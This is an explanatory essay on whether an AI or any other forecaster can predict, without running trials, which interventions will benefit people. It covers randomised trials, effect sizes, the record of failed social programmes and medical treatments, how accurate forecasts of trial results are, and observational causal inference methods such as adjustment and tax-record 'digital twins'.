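# Whether an AI can know in advance which actions will be good for people without trying them

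## What would it mean to know in advance that an action is good for people?

An intervention is an action meant to change other people's circumstances, such as a payment, a lesson, a rule or a service. Governments, hospitals, schools and charities often choose interventions, and they want to know beforehand whether the people affected will be better off. One way to find out is to run a trial, which means giving the intervention to some people, withholding it from others, and comparing the two groups later. Trials take money and time, and they can harm participants if the intervention is a bad one. The alternative is to predict the effects using expert judgement, theory or, increasingly, an AI system. If such predictions were accurate enough, many trials would be unnecessary.

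The question matters now because some people in the AI industry reportedly favour letting AI make certain decisions once it has demonstrably done better than any person. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 25 November, attributed this view to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and to others. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek the same day. Axios stood by its story.

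### Three questions in one

Suppose a town is considering free evening tutoring for its ten-year-olds. Knowing in advance that the tutoring will be good for them means knowing what will happen to them if they get it, what will happen if they don't, and whether the difference is good for the children themselves.

A forecaster can get one of these right and another wrong. The children's reading scores might rise by exactly the predicted amount, but only because they would have risen that much without the tutoring. Or the tutoring might raise the scores but take up evenings that the children would have spent with friends, and leave them no better off.

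The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the intervention. It is easy to forget because nobody ever sees it. *The ethics of clinical trials* points out that a patient who improves after a new treatment might have recovered without it, or might have done better on a different one. The treatment effect is the difference that an intervention makes to an outcome compared with the counterfactual, so its size depends on what the alternative is. Tutoring may help a lot compared with an empty evening but very little compared with a good homework club.

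### Why nobody observes the effect on one person

In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland set out the standard notation for an action's effect on a person, which he credits to Donald Rubin. Each person has two possible outcomes, Y₁ with the intervention and Y₀ without it, and the individual treatment effect is Y₁ − Y₀. But a person either receives the intervention or does not, so one of the two numbers is always missing. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, a fourth grader takes a test after a year on a new arithmetic programme, and there is no score for the same child after spending that year on ordinary arithmetic.

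People get round the problem in daily life. Someone who wants to know what a light switch does will flick it on and off and compare the results. Holland points out that this works only if the room responds the same way from one moment to the next and the first flick doesn't affect the result of the second. Both assumptions are reasonable for a light bulb but not for a child, who cannot unlearn a year of arithmetic and start again. Laboratory scientists can also prepare two specimens so alike that one can stand in for the other, but this can't be done with children either.

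The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2021), in *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, notes that no method, including a trial, lets a researcher directly observe an individual treatment effect. An AI might correctly predict that tutoring will raise one child's score by eight points, but nobody could confirm the prediction by watching that child. Evidence that such predictions are accurate has to come largely from groups.

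### How chance reveals an average

The average treatment effect is the mean of the individual effects across a group. Researchers can estimate it because the average of a set of differences equals the difference between the averages.

average of (Y₁ − Y₀) = (average of Y₁) − (average of Y₀)

The left side requires both outcomes from every person, but for the right side we can measure the first average in some people and the second in others.

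The comparison then depends on which children are tutored. If parents decide, the keenest families may sign up, and their children might have done well anyway. Keenness would then be a confounder, meaning something that influences both who receives an intervention and how they fare. The gap in scores between tutored and untutored children would combine the effect of the tutoring on those who had it with the gap the two groups would have shown without it, and no one could separate the two from the scores alone.

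A randomised trial deals with this by letting chance decide who receives the intervention. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) contrasts this with assignment by a clinician's hunch or a patient's prognosis. A coin toss does not depend on how keen a family is, how well a child sleeps, or any other influence, including those nobody has thought to measure. Both groups are therefore random draws from the same pool of children. The average score in the tutored group estimates what the whole pool would have averaged with tutoring, and the average in the untutored group estimates what it would have averaged without. The untutored group thus supplies the missing counterfactual for the tutored group, though not for any individual child. Subtracting the untutored average from the tutored average estimates the average treatment effect. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024)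 states this result as a theorem that holds if researchers carry out the trial correctly.

Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), call this result remarkable because it needs so few assumptions. The researcher needs no theory of how tutoring works and no list of the other things that affect reading. But Deaton and Cartwright also think that many people trust trials too much, and they stress that randomisation does not guarantee that the two groups are alike in any particular trial. The method is right on average over many imagined repetitions with the same children, but in a single trial the coin may put more of the strong readers in one group. Such imbalances tend to shrink as the groups grow. Researchers use the standard error to measure how far chance alone typically moves the estimate from the truth.

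### A worked example

Say that 200 children apply and chance gives 100 of them a place. At the end of the year 60 of the tutored children pass a reading test, against 50 of the others. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.07,

or about 7 points. By the usual rule of thumb, the true effect lies within two standard errors of the estimate in about 95 trials out of 100, which here gives a range from roughly −4 to +24 points. Tutoring that did nothing at all would still produce a gap of 10 points or more, in one direction or the other, in about 15 such trials out of 100. So chance could explain the result.

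Now suppose the trial has 2,000 children in each group and the same pass rates. The standard error falls to about 1.6 points and the range narrows to between 7 and 13, so luck is no longer a believable explanation.

Even the larger trial cannot show how many children the tutoring helps or harms. An effect of 10 points could mean that, in every 100 children, 10 pass because of the tutoring and none fail because of it, or that 50 pass because of it and 40 fail because of it. Either way, the pass rates are 60% with tutoring and 50% without. Deaton and Cartwright point out that, without further assumptions, a trial identifies the mean of the individual effects but not their median or how widely they vary. Researchers can look for clues by estimating the effect separately for groups such as weak and strong readers. If the averages differ, the tutoring does not affect everyone equally. But Holland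 warns that if individual effects vary a great deal, the average may be irrelevant to any given person, however carefully it was estimated.

### How big is an effect?

A pass rate is easy to understand, but an improvement of four points on a reading scale or two on a depression questionnaire means little to anyone who does not use those scales. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies between people, so that effects on different outcomes are on the same scale.

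*It's the Effect Size, Stupid* (Coe, 2002) illustrates effect sizes with the psychologist Jacob Cohen's comparison of girls' heights. In the United States, the average heights of 15- and 16-year-old girls differ by about 0.2 SD, and those of 14- and 18-year-old girls by about 0.5 SD. Cohen thought the larger difference was visible to the naked eye, but the smaller one would be hard to notice. An effect of 0.2 SD moves the average person from the middle of the comparison group to above 58% of it.

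Most educational programmes have smaller effects than that. Evans and Yuan (2022), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, collected 234 studies from low- and middle-income countries and found that the median effect on learning in randomised trials was 0.10 SD. The education researcher Matthew Kraft found the same median in rich countries, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, and he proposed calling anything above 0.20 SD large, though Cohen had called 0.2 small. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that effects that look small by Cohen's standards are large compared with those of most programmes in the field.

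Effects this small are hard to measure in trials and hard to forecast. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of an effect is about 0.14 SD, which is larger than the typical effect. It falls to about 0.03 SD with 2,000 people in each group. A forecast that is off by 0.10 SD has an error as large as the typical effect.

### Good for whom, and in what sense?

A trial measures the outcomes that its designers chose, and a reading score is not the same thing as a good life. Well-being, in the sense that philosophers use, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three main groups:

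- Hedonist theories hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasant over painful experience, so a predictor would have to foresee how a life will feel.
- Desire theories hold that it is the satisfaction of a person's preferences, so a predictor would have to foresee what the person will want as well as what the person will get.
- Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people even if they bring no pleasure and nobody wants them, so a predictor would need the right list.

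For many interventions, the choice of account hardly matters. Relieving severe pain, for example, is good for a person on almost any view. The choice matters more for the tutoring. A child who dislikes every lesson and never comes to care about books, but still learns a good deal, has gained something on a list that includes knowledge and perhaps nothing on the other two accounts. Even a perfect forecast of the child's reading scores would not settle that disagreement.

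A theory of well-being also does not settle what anyone may do to other people, so knowing that an action would be good for them does not by itself give anyone the right to take it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person can hold firm views about what is good for others and still oppose all interference in their lives.

### What "without trying" can mean

An action can be untried in several ways, and some make prediction much harder than others. A town may have run no trial of tutoring among its own children, although other towns have run dozens. Or nobody may have tested the action anywhere, as with a new style of tutoring that combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. In that case, a forecaster can still reason from trials of similar lessons. The hardest cases are actions unlike anything people have experienced, such as a drug that doubled the length of human life,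 where a forecaster would have only general knowledge of bodies, minds and societies to go on.

Almost every forecast of an intervention's effects draws on past trials, including those of an AI system that has learned from published research. When such a system predicts the effect of tutoring in a new town, other people have already done much of the testing. So the practical question is usually whether results from elsewhere are enough for the town to skip its own trial, rather than whether anyone could have predicted the effect without any trials.

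A trial does not remove the need for prediction. Cartwright observes that the people a decision affects are seldom the people who took part in the study. The decision may be about people in another place, or about a single pupil or village. Even a town that tests tutoring on its own children this year has to predict whether next year's children will respond the same way.

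## How often have confident predictions about what helps people been wrong?

Anyone who launches a programme to help people is predicting that it will work. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested many of these predictions in randomised trials, especially in the United States. The usual summary is that most programmes do much less than their supporters expected. The best-known version comes from the American sociologist Peter Rossi.

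### Rossi's laws

Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, condensed about twenty years of evaluations into four "laws":

- Iron Law: before anyone evaluates a large social programme, the best estimate of its measured effect is zero.
- Stainless Steel Law: the better the design of an evaluation, the more likely it is to show no effect.
- Brass Law: programmes that try to change individuals, such as prisoner rehabilitation, are especially likely to fail.
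- Zinc Law: people only evaluate programmes that are likely to fail.

Rossi attributed the Stainless Steel Law to confounding. People who choose a programme, or are picked by its staff, might have improved anyway, so the apparent effect often disappears when participation is randomised.

Rossi also described where predictions go wrong. A programme's designers may misunderstand the problem, choose the wrong remedy, or fail to deliver it properly. Many attempts to rehabilitate prisoners, for example, assumed that crime stems from a disordered personality. Rossi considered this a poor basis for crime policy, and good therapy would not have rescued programmes built on it.

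In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, a talk from October 2003, Rossi (2003) admitted that he had done no empirical research for his Iron and Stainless Steel Laws. He had based them on a strong impression he formed from reading a large number of evaluations. By then he thought that nobody could take the laws seriously as he had first stated them, because many well-run trials had found substantial effects. He still believed that most evaluations found little or no effect, and that most were too poorly designed to be credible. Twenty years later, in *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, Brown (2023) similarly concluded that the Iron Law is somewhat overstated but that failures far outnumber successes.

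### Counting the results

In *Federal Programs for Youth*, Baron and Sawhill (2010) reviewed every case since 1990 in which a randomised trial had tested an entire US federal social programme. Nine of the ten programmes showed weak or no positive effects. These included Job Corps, which trains disadvantaged young people for work, and Head Start, a preschool programme that cost $7 billion a year. The exception was Early Head Start, a related programme for younger children, which had modest benefits.

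A later count by Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews programme evaluations, found disappointing results in 11 of 13 such trials. Early Head Start had moved to the disappointing group because its benefits had vanished by the time the children were ten. The clearest success, a residential programme for teenagers who had dropped out of high school, raised their earnings by 20% three years later.

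Carefully chosen programmes can have disappointing results too, not just large federal ones, which are often loosely run. Jeffrey Liebman, who has run large trials and worked as a federal budget official, argues in Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* that even the most admired programmes often show negligible effects. One of his examples is the Camden Coalition, which gave intensive support to patients who used hospitals very heavily and had attracted national praise before a trial tested it.

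The sample is larger in education. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, analysed 141 trials with 1.2 million pupils. Two funders, one British and one American, commissioned the trials to test interventions that looked promising, and both publish every result. Earlier research had led people to expect effects of 0.25 to 0.50 SD, but the average was 0.06 SD. According to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*, this means that a randomly chosen pupil who received the intervention would outscore a randomly chosen pupil who did not 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

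### Two programmes that did harm

A programme that achieves nothing wastes money and time. Some have left people worse off.

In the 1930s the Boston physician Richard Cabot set out to show that steady friendship from a caring adult could keep boys out of trouble. His team paired boys from Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, who had similar backgrounds, and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. For about five years, counsellors visited the chosen boys at home, typically twice a month, and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study ended in 1945 with 253 pairs.

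The first follow-ups found no difference in delinquency. The criminologist Joan McCord traced the participants about thirty years after the programme and published the results in 1978. About two-thirds of the men who had received help said it had done them good. But the men who had received help were more likely than the others to have committed more than one crime and to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and they had tended to die younger. The difference in mortality may not have lasted, since Brandon Welsh and colleagues found no significant gap when they followed the men into old age. The cause of the harm remains uncertain, but Thomas Dishion, McCord and François Poulin suggested in 1999 that the summer camps were partly to blame, because they brought troubled boys together and let them encourage one another to misbehave.

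In the late 1970s, a programme called Scared Straight began bringing teenagers to Rahway State Prison in New Jersey, where prisoners serving long sentences told them in brutal detail what life inside was like. The organisers expected fear to keep the teenagers out of crime, and a popular documentary reported that it did. James Finckenauer, a criminologist, compared teenagers who had visited the prison with others who had not, 81 in all. Within six months, 41% of the visitors had committed a new offence, against 11% of the others. His study was small, but according to GiveWell's *Social Programs That Just Don't Work*, a systematic review of nine trials for the Cochrane Library also concluded that the visits probably increase delinquency compared with doing nothing. Governments were still funding such programmes in 2011.

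In both cases the people involved sincerely believed the programme worked, and they had reasons to. A counsellor sees a boy stay out of trouble, and a man remembers a kind visitor, but neither can know how the boy would have turned out without the programme.

### A mechanism that misled doctors

Medical researchers often know in some detail how a treatment acts on the body, but that knowledge can still lead them to wrong predictions, as it did with a set of heart drugs.

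In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and that drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. Many doctors inferred that the drugs would save lives and prescribed them for that purpose.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the reasoning. Its investigators first gave the drugs to each patient, then randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed to either continue with a drug or receive a placebo. In 1989 the investigators stopped using encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

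The doctors correctly predicted how the drugs would affect the heartbeat, but they were wrong about whether this would help the patient. The extra beats were probably more a sign of a damaged heart than the cause of the deaths, and the drugs could also trigger fatal rhythms. Doctors were unlikely to notice the harm in their own practices, because their patients were already at high risk and a death looked like a result of the disease.

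### How accurate are forecasts of trials?

The supporters of failed programmes were too hopeful, but they were not neutral judges. A fairer test of prediction is to ask outsiders to forecast a trial's result before anyone knows it.

The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers post planned studies and invite people to forecast the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the first 100 projects, posted from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts. On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects. But the average forecast for a question was quite predictive of the actual effect, so forecasters had a useful sense of which effects would be larger.

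Academics were more accurate than other people, though expertise in the field of the study made no difference. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) also found that field did not improve accuracy, nor did academic rank or citations. A forecaster's confidence is at best an unreliable guide to accuracy. In the platform data, more confident people were less accurate. Vivalt (2025) noted that this differs from most earlier research and attributed it to a group of overconfident forecasters. DellaVigna and Pope had found that confidence was a somewhat useful sign of accuracy, especially among non-experts.

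*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared behavioural scientists' predictions with simple rules, such as assuming that interventions have no effect. The scientists did not consistently beat the rules and often did worse.

This is compatible with the platform results, because a forecaster can rank interventions well and still get their sizes badly wrong. Suppose three programmes have true effects of 0, 0.05 and 0.10 SD, and a forecaster predicts 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The order is right, but the average error is 0.25 SD. Predicting zero every time would give an average error of only 0.05. Dividing the forecasts by four gives 0.05, 0.075 and 0.10, which reduces the average error to 0.025, half the error from predicting zero. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend a correction of this kind, known as shrinkage, along with giving more weight to people who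 have forecast well before. In practice, the size of the correction has to be estimated from past forecasts whose results are known.

Forecasters sometimes also get the pattern wrong, which shrinkage cannot fix. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world to see how many people would return them. Economists expected people to return 69% of wallets with no money, 69% of those with $13 and 66% of those with $94. People actually returned 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists had not foreseen that people would return more wallets when the wallets held more money. Evans and colleagues have also collected 104 papers that compare forecasts with results, and found that some ways of combining forecasts beat random guessing at picking the better of two policies.

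### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

A trial of AI coding tools shows that people can also misjudge an effect after experiencing it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 programmers who worked on large, mature software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

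Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. After reading a detailed description of the study, experts in economics predicted a cut of 39% and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The uncertainty range was 2% to 39% longer, so even a small saving looked unlikely. After the study, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

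This result concerned tools from February to June 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to other settings or later models. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with 57 programmers and newer tools. Ten programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less, though a slowdown remained possible in both groups. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the study or held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. In a survey that May, people told METR (2026) that AI made them about three times as fast. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised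 the value of their work.

So the original forecasts were wrong about the tools of the time, even if they have the right direction for today's tools. The episode also shows that people who use something every day still need a comparison to know whether it helps.

### Is the record as bad as it looks?

One good reason to doubt that almost nothing works is that a trial can miss a real benefit. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated that if an educational programme had a true effect of 0.06 SD, the average trial in their collection would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The share of trials that found a statistically significant benefit was also 23%, about what we would expect if all 141 programmes had worked to that same small degree. They probably didn't, because the results varied more than chance alone would explain. But not all of the other 77% are evidence that a programme failed.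 When Lortie-Forgues and Inglis tested whether each trial's data favoured a benefit or no effect, about 38% favoured no effect, 23% favoured a benefit, and 40% were inconclusive.

According to Baron and Sawhill's *We Need a New Start for Head Start* (2010), the Head Start trial compared its children with others whose families could use the usual community services, so a small difference between the groups might mean that both had been helped. And a federal programme pays for hundreds of local projects, so some can work well and others do harm even when the average effect is near zero.

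The deepest objection is that nobody runs a trial when the benefit is obvious, so the obvious successes never enter the record. In 2003 the doctors Gordon Smith and Jill Pell illustrated the point with a mock review in the British Medical Journal. They had searched for randomised trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that people who insist on trial evidence should volunteer for one. In 2018 Robert Yeh and colleagues ran a parachute trial, but only people who did not need a parachute agreed to take part. The 23 volunteers jumped from aircraft parked on the ground, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack, and the parachutes made no difference.

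Rossi made the same point about social policy with his Zinc Law. His example was Social Security, the American public pension, which he considered the country's most successful social programme. Nobody had rigorously evaluated it, because everyone could see that paying pensions raises retired people's incomes.

But people are too quick to compare their favourite treatment to a parachute. Michael Hayes and colleagues (2018) found 35 medical practices that other authors had compared to parachutes in print. Researchers had completed or begun trials of 22 of them, and only six had shown a clear benefit. The doctors who prescribed heart-rhythm drugs before CAST had been confident too. A real parachute is different because everyone already knows that people who fall from a plane without one almost always die, and because its benefit is enormous and comes within minutes. With a mentoring scheme,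 nobody knows how a particular boy would have turned out without it, the benefit is likely to be modest, and it may take decades to appear.

### What should a forecaster expect?

The record supports a base rate, a starting estimate to adjust for what is known about a particular case. It applies to social and educational programmes that looked promising but were uncertain enough for someone to test. Only one of the 13 federal programmes showed a clear benefit, with a second on the borderline, and only 23% of the education trials did. GiveWell reports that David Anderson of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American non-profit, estimated that 75% of rigorous evaluations had disappointing results. The average effect is slightly above zero, and in the education trials it was around 0.05 SD.

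Harm seems less common than failure. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), which uses recent trials to test AI forecasts, found relatively few negative effects. But both mainstream and eccentric programmes sometimes cause harm. According to Straight Talk on Evidence, a large trial of Tennessee's public preschool programme found that it lowered children's later achievement.

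The base rate does not apply to actions whose benefit is direct and whose alternative is well understood, such as feeding a starving person. Many actions have some effects that are this predictable and others that are less certain. When the US government tested guaranteed incomes, Rossi observed, nobody doubted that the payments would give poor people more money. The experiments tested less certain effects, such as whether people would work less or divorce more often. In a recent American study, participants received $1,000 a month for three years, but Vivalt, one of the researchers, reported that their well-being was higher than the comparison group's only in the first year.

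## How much can be learned about an action's effects without taking it?

Past trials give a forecaster a starting estimate, but it is the same for every promising programme. A forecaster can improve on it without running a trial by studying people who have already received the intervention. Tax offices, hospitals and schools hold records on millions of people, and machine learning can find patterns in them that people would miss. But these patterns are correlations, and a town considering a new service needs to know what effect introducing it would have.

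### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions about causes into three levels. For a service that supports families in difficulty, they might be:

- Association: how do the families who use the service fare?
- Intervention: how would families fare if the town gave the service to all of them?
- Counterfactual: one family used the service and still broke up. Would it have stayed together without it?

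P(Y | X) is the probability of an outcome Y among people who happen to have X. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X. When a barometer's needle drops, rain is likely, so P(rain | low needle) is high. Pushing the needle down does not cause rain, so P(rain | do(low needle)) is the ordinary chance of rain.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines an intervention as a change to a causal model, which lists what determines each variable. To represent do(X), we delete whatever normally determines X, fix X at the chosen value and leave the rest of the model unchanged. A randomised trial does much the same in practice, because a coin toss replaces people's usual reasons for using a service. Researchers can therefore use trials to answer questions about interventions, but not the counterfactual question about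 one family, because that family can't live through the same year twice.

### A helpful service that looks harmful

Suppose a town has 1,000 families in difficulty, and those in severe difficulty are much more likely to use the service.

| Difficulty | Used the service | Good outcome | Did not use it | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 80 (80%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
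| All | 500 | 240 (48%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

Overall, 48% of families that used the service had a good outcome, compared with 62% of families that didn't. But users did 10 percentage points better than non-users both among families in severe difficulty and among those in mild difficulty. The overall figures are misleading because most users were in severe difficulty to begin with and most non-users were not. If severity is the only confounder, the service raises a family's chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points.

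To work out what would happen if every family used the service, we apply the users' success rates to the town's actual mix of families, which is half severe and half mild:

P(good | do(service)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

P(good | do(no service)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50

Now suppose nobody recorded severity, so the town has only the bottom row of the table. Those totals fit the helpful service just described, but they also fit a harmful one. Severe and mild families could use the service equally often, and it could reduce good outcomes by 14 points in both groups, from 42% to 28% in severe cases and from 82% to 68% in mild ones. Users would again average 48% and non-users 62%.

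The totals do rule out some possibilities. If all 1,000 families had used the service, the 240 users who did well would still have done well, and so would anywhere from none to all of the 500 non-users, for a success rate between 24% and 74%. If no family had used it, the same reasoning gives a rate between 31% and 81%. The effect therefore lies between −57 and +43 percentage points. Data on a million families with the same percentages would give the same range, but an assumption can narrow it. If the town knew that the service made no family worse off, the range would shrink to between 0 and +43.

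### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for almost all causal systems, someone who knew exactly how often every combination of observed facts occurs could not work out from that alone what every intervention would do. Nor could they answer every counterfactual question from perfect knowledge of interventions. "Almost all" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of being an exception.

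Observations alone never determine what an intervention would do. Whenever observed variables are related, we can invent a system in which one hidden cause determines all of them and none affects any other. In the town, a hidden trait might decide both whether a family uses the service and how the family fares, while the service does nothing. The records would look exactly the same as if the service had an effect.

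The theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the frequencies, so more data or computing power does not get around it. Researchers who work with very large datasets, including staff of Netflix, Microsoft and OpenAI, write that even an estimate from millions of observations is credible only under assumptions that connect the data to the causal question (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, *From More to Better*, 2026).

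Bareinboim and colleagues warn that the theorem doesn't prove experiments are the only way to learn about effects. It covers what can be learned from observations alone, and people usually know something about causes as well. In parts of physics and molecular biology, they know the mechanisms well enough to calculate what an intervention would do. Nobody understands families that well, but partial knowledge can be enough. In the example, the town only needed to know that severity was the one confounder.

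### Supplying the missing assumptions

The calculation for the town is an example of adjustment. In general, where Z stands for the confounders,

P(Y | do(X)) = the sum, over every value z of Z, of P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

Adjustment depends on two conditions, which Imbens and Xu (2024) discuss in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The first is overlap, which means that for each kind of person who received the intervention, there are similar people who did not. If every family in severe difficulty had used the service, the data would contain no evidence of how such families fare without it. The second is unconfoundedness, which means that among people who look alike in the data, who receives the intervention is as good as random. Researchers can check overlap in the data, but they cannot directly test unconfoundedness, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed.

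They can look for warning signs with a placebo test, which applies the method to an outcome that the intervention could not have affected. The town might estimate the "effect" of the service on how families were doing the year before they used it. An estimate far from zero suggests that the groups differed in some way the adjustment missed.

Researchers using a natural experiment instead assume that something close to chance, such as a lottery or an administrative rule, has already pushed some people towards the intervention. Say the town invited only families with even case numbers to use the service. Of the invited families, 60% used it and 56% had good outcomes. Of the others, 40% used it and 54% had good outcomes. The invitation raised use by 20 points and good outcomes by 2 points, so the estimated effect of the service is 2 / 20 = 0.10, or 10 points.

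Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, set out the conditions for this calculation. The invitation must change how many families use the service, must be unrelated to their circumstances, must affect outcomes only through the service, and must not discourage any family from using it. Even then, the result generally applies only to families who used the service because of the invitation. Jung and colleagues also tested AI models built to estimate causal effects from datasets, keeping the true effects the same while varying which facts the models were given. No model did best in every case, and the rankings changed depending on those facts.

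Imbens and Xu describe a real case in which the assumptions look sound. Researchers surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s to learn how the size of a prize affected their later earnings. Winners of large and small prizes differed, perhaps because some had bought more tickets. But the researchers had six years of pre-win earnings data, and placebo tests on these data supported the comparison.

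### Job training: a famous failure

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested statistical adjustment against a randomised trial. In the trial, a job programme for Americans with very poor prospects, including former prisoners and mothers on welfare, raised yearly earnings by $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys and used the standard methods of the time to adjust for differences between the groups. The estimates varied widely by method, and many wrongly suggested that the programme had cut earnings by a large amount.

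The groups were too different. In 1975, before the training, the men in the trial earned about $3,000 on average, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for the men in the two surveys.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba studied men with two years of earlier earnings on record. By comparing them only with similar men in the surveys, they came close to the trial's estimate for that group, $1,794. Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with newer methods, including machine learning, and several again came close when the comparison group came from one of the surveys. But all of the methods failed a placebo test, because they showed large losses in 1975 earnings, which the later training could not have caused. The newer methods also failed to reproduce the trial's result for LaLonde's original sample of men. Researchers could tell which estimates were right only by comparing them with the trial's.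 Imbens and Xu think the good match for Dehejia and Wahba's group may have given researchers false confidence.

Estimating who benefits is even harder than estimating the average effect. In the data where the average matched, one method's estimates for men with different backgrounds ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102. The same method applied to the trial itself gave a much narrower range, from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. *Do contemporary causal inference models capture real-world heterogeneity?* (2025) reports a test of 16 methods on 12 datasets. In 62% of cases, the estimates were less accurate than assuming the intervention had no effect on anyone.

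### Hormone therapy

Doctors prescribe hormones to relieve the symptoms of menopause, and by the 1990s many also believed that hormones protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a 1998 analysis of pooled observational studies, in which women who took oestrogen and progestin together had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease than women who took no hormones. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of more than 16,000 women, reported that the same combination raised the risk by 29% compared with a placebo.

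Hernán, Alonso and Logan concluded that differences in the time since menopause and in the length of follow-up could largely explain the gap between the trial and the Nurses' Health Study, a large observational study. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* points out that most women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already high. Follow-up matters because comparing current users with non-users can miss women who fell ill soon after starting. Confounding may explain some of the remaining gap, since women who chose hormones may have been healthier already.

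So the trial and the observational studies partly measured different things, but they agreed on some effects. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* compared 26 trials with 47 observational studies and found a higher risk of blood clots in the veins in both. Still, in 1998 nobody could tell from the observational studies which of their results would hold up. A doctor who prescribed the combination to protect the heart of a woman long past menopause was more likely to raise her risk of heart disease than to lower it.

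### Job training again, with much better data

Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, returned to LaLonde's problem by linking participants in job programmes to the tax records of all American adults, 327 million people, from 1999 to 2025. They used machine learning to model how non-participants' earnings develop, then used the model to predict what each participant would have earned without the programme. They estimated the effect by subtracting this prediction from the participant's actual earnings.

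Chetty and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of 37 randomised trials and found a correlation of 0.93. For Year Up United, which gives young adults classroom training and an internship, the model's estimate of the gain was $10,116 a year and the trial's was $9,627. For a programme of subsidised jobs in Los Angeles, the figures were $1,913 and $2,004.

The model's typical error was $2,073, slightly less than the trials' $2,126. The model could do better because a trial with a few hundred participants can be well off by chance. Bias typically put the model off by $1,717, but chance added much less to its error because it drew on so many people. Its small advantage depends on having records of more participants than a trial has. With only the trials' own participants, its error would have been $2,257. A large enough trial in the right place and year would be more accurate than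 the model.

This worked where LaLonde's attempt failed partly because the tax records contained years of past earnings, which influence both who enrols in job training and what they earn later. The model's typical bias was $10,603 when it used only age, sex and family circumstances, $3,822 when it used only work histories, and $1,717 when it used everything. A simpler statistical model with the same information and a similarly large sample had a bias of $2,698, and methods like LaLonde's had a bias of $4,485. Chetty and colleagues concluded that the rich histories, the flexible model and the huge population were all necessary.

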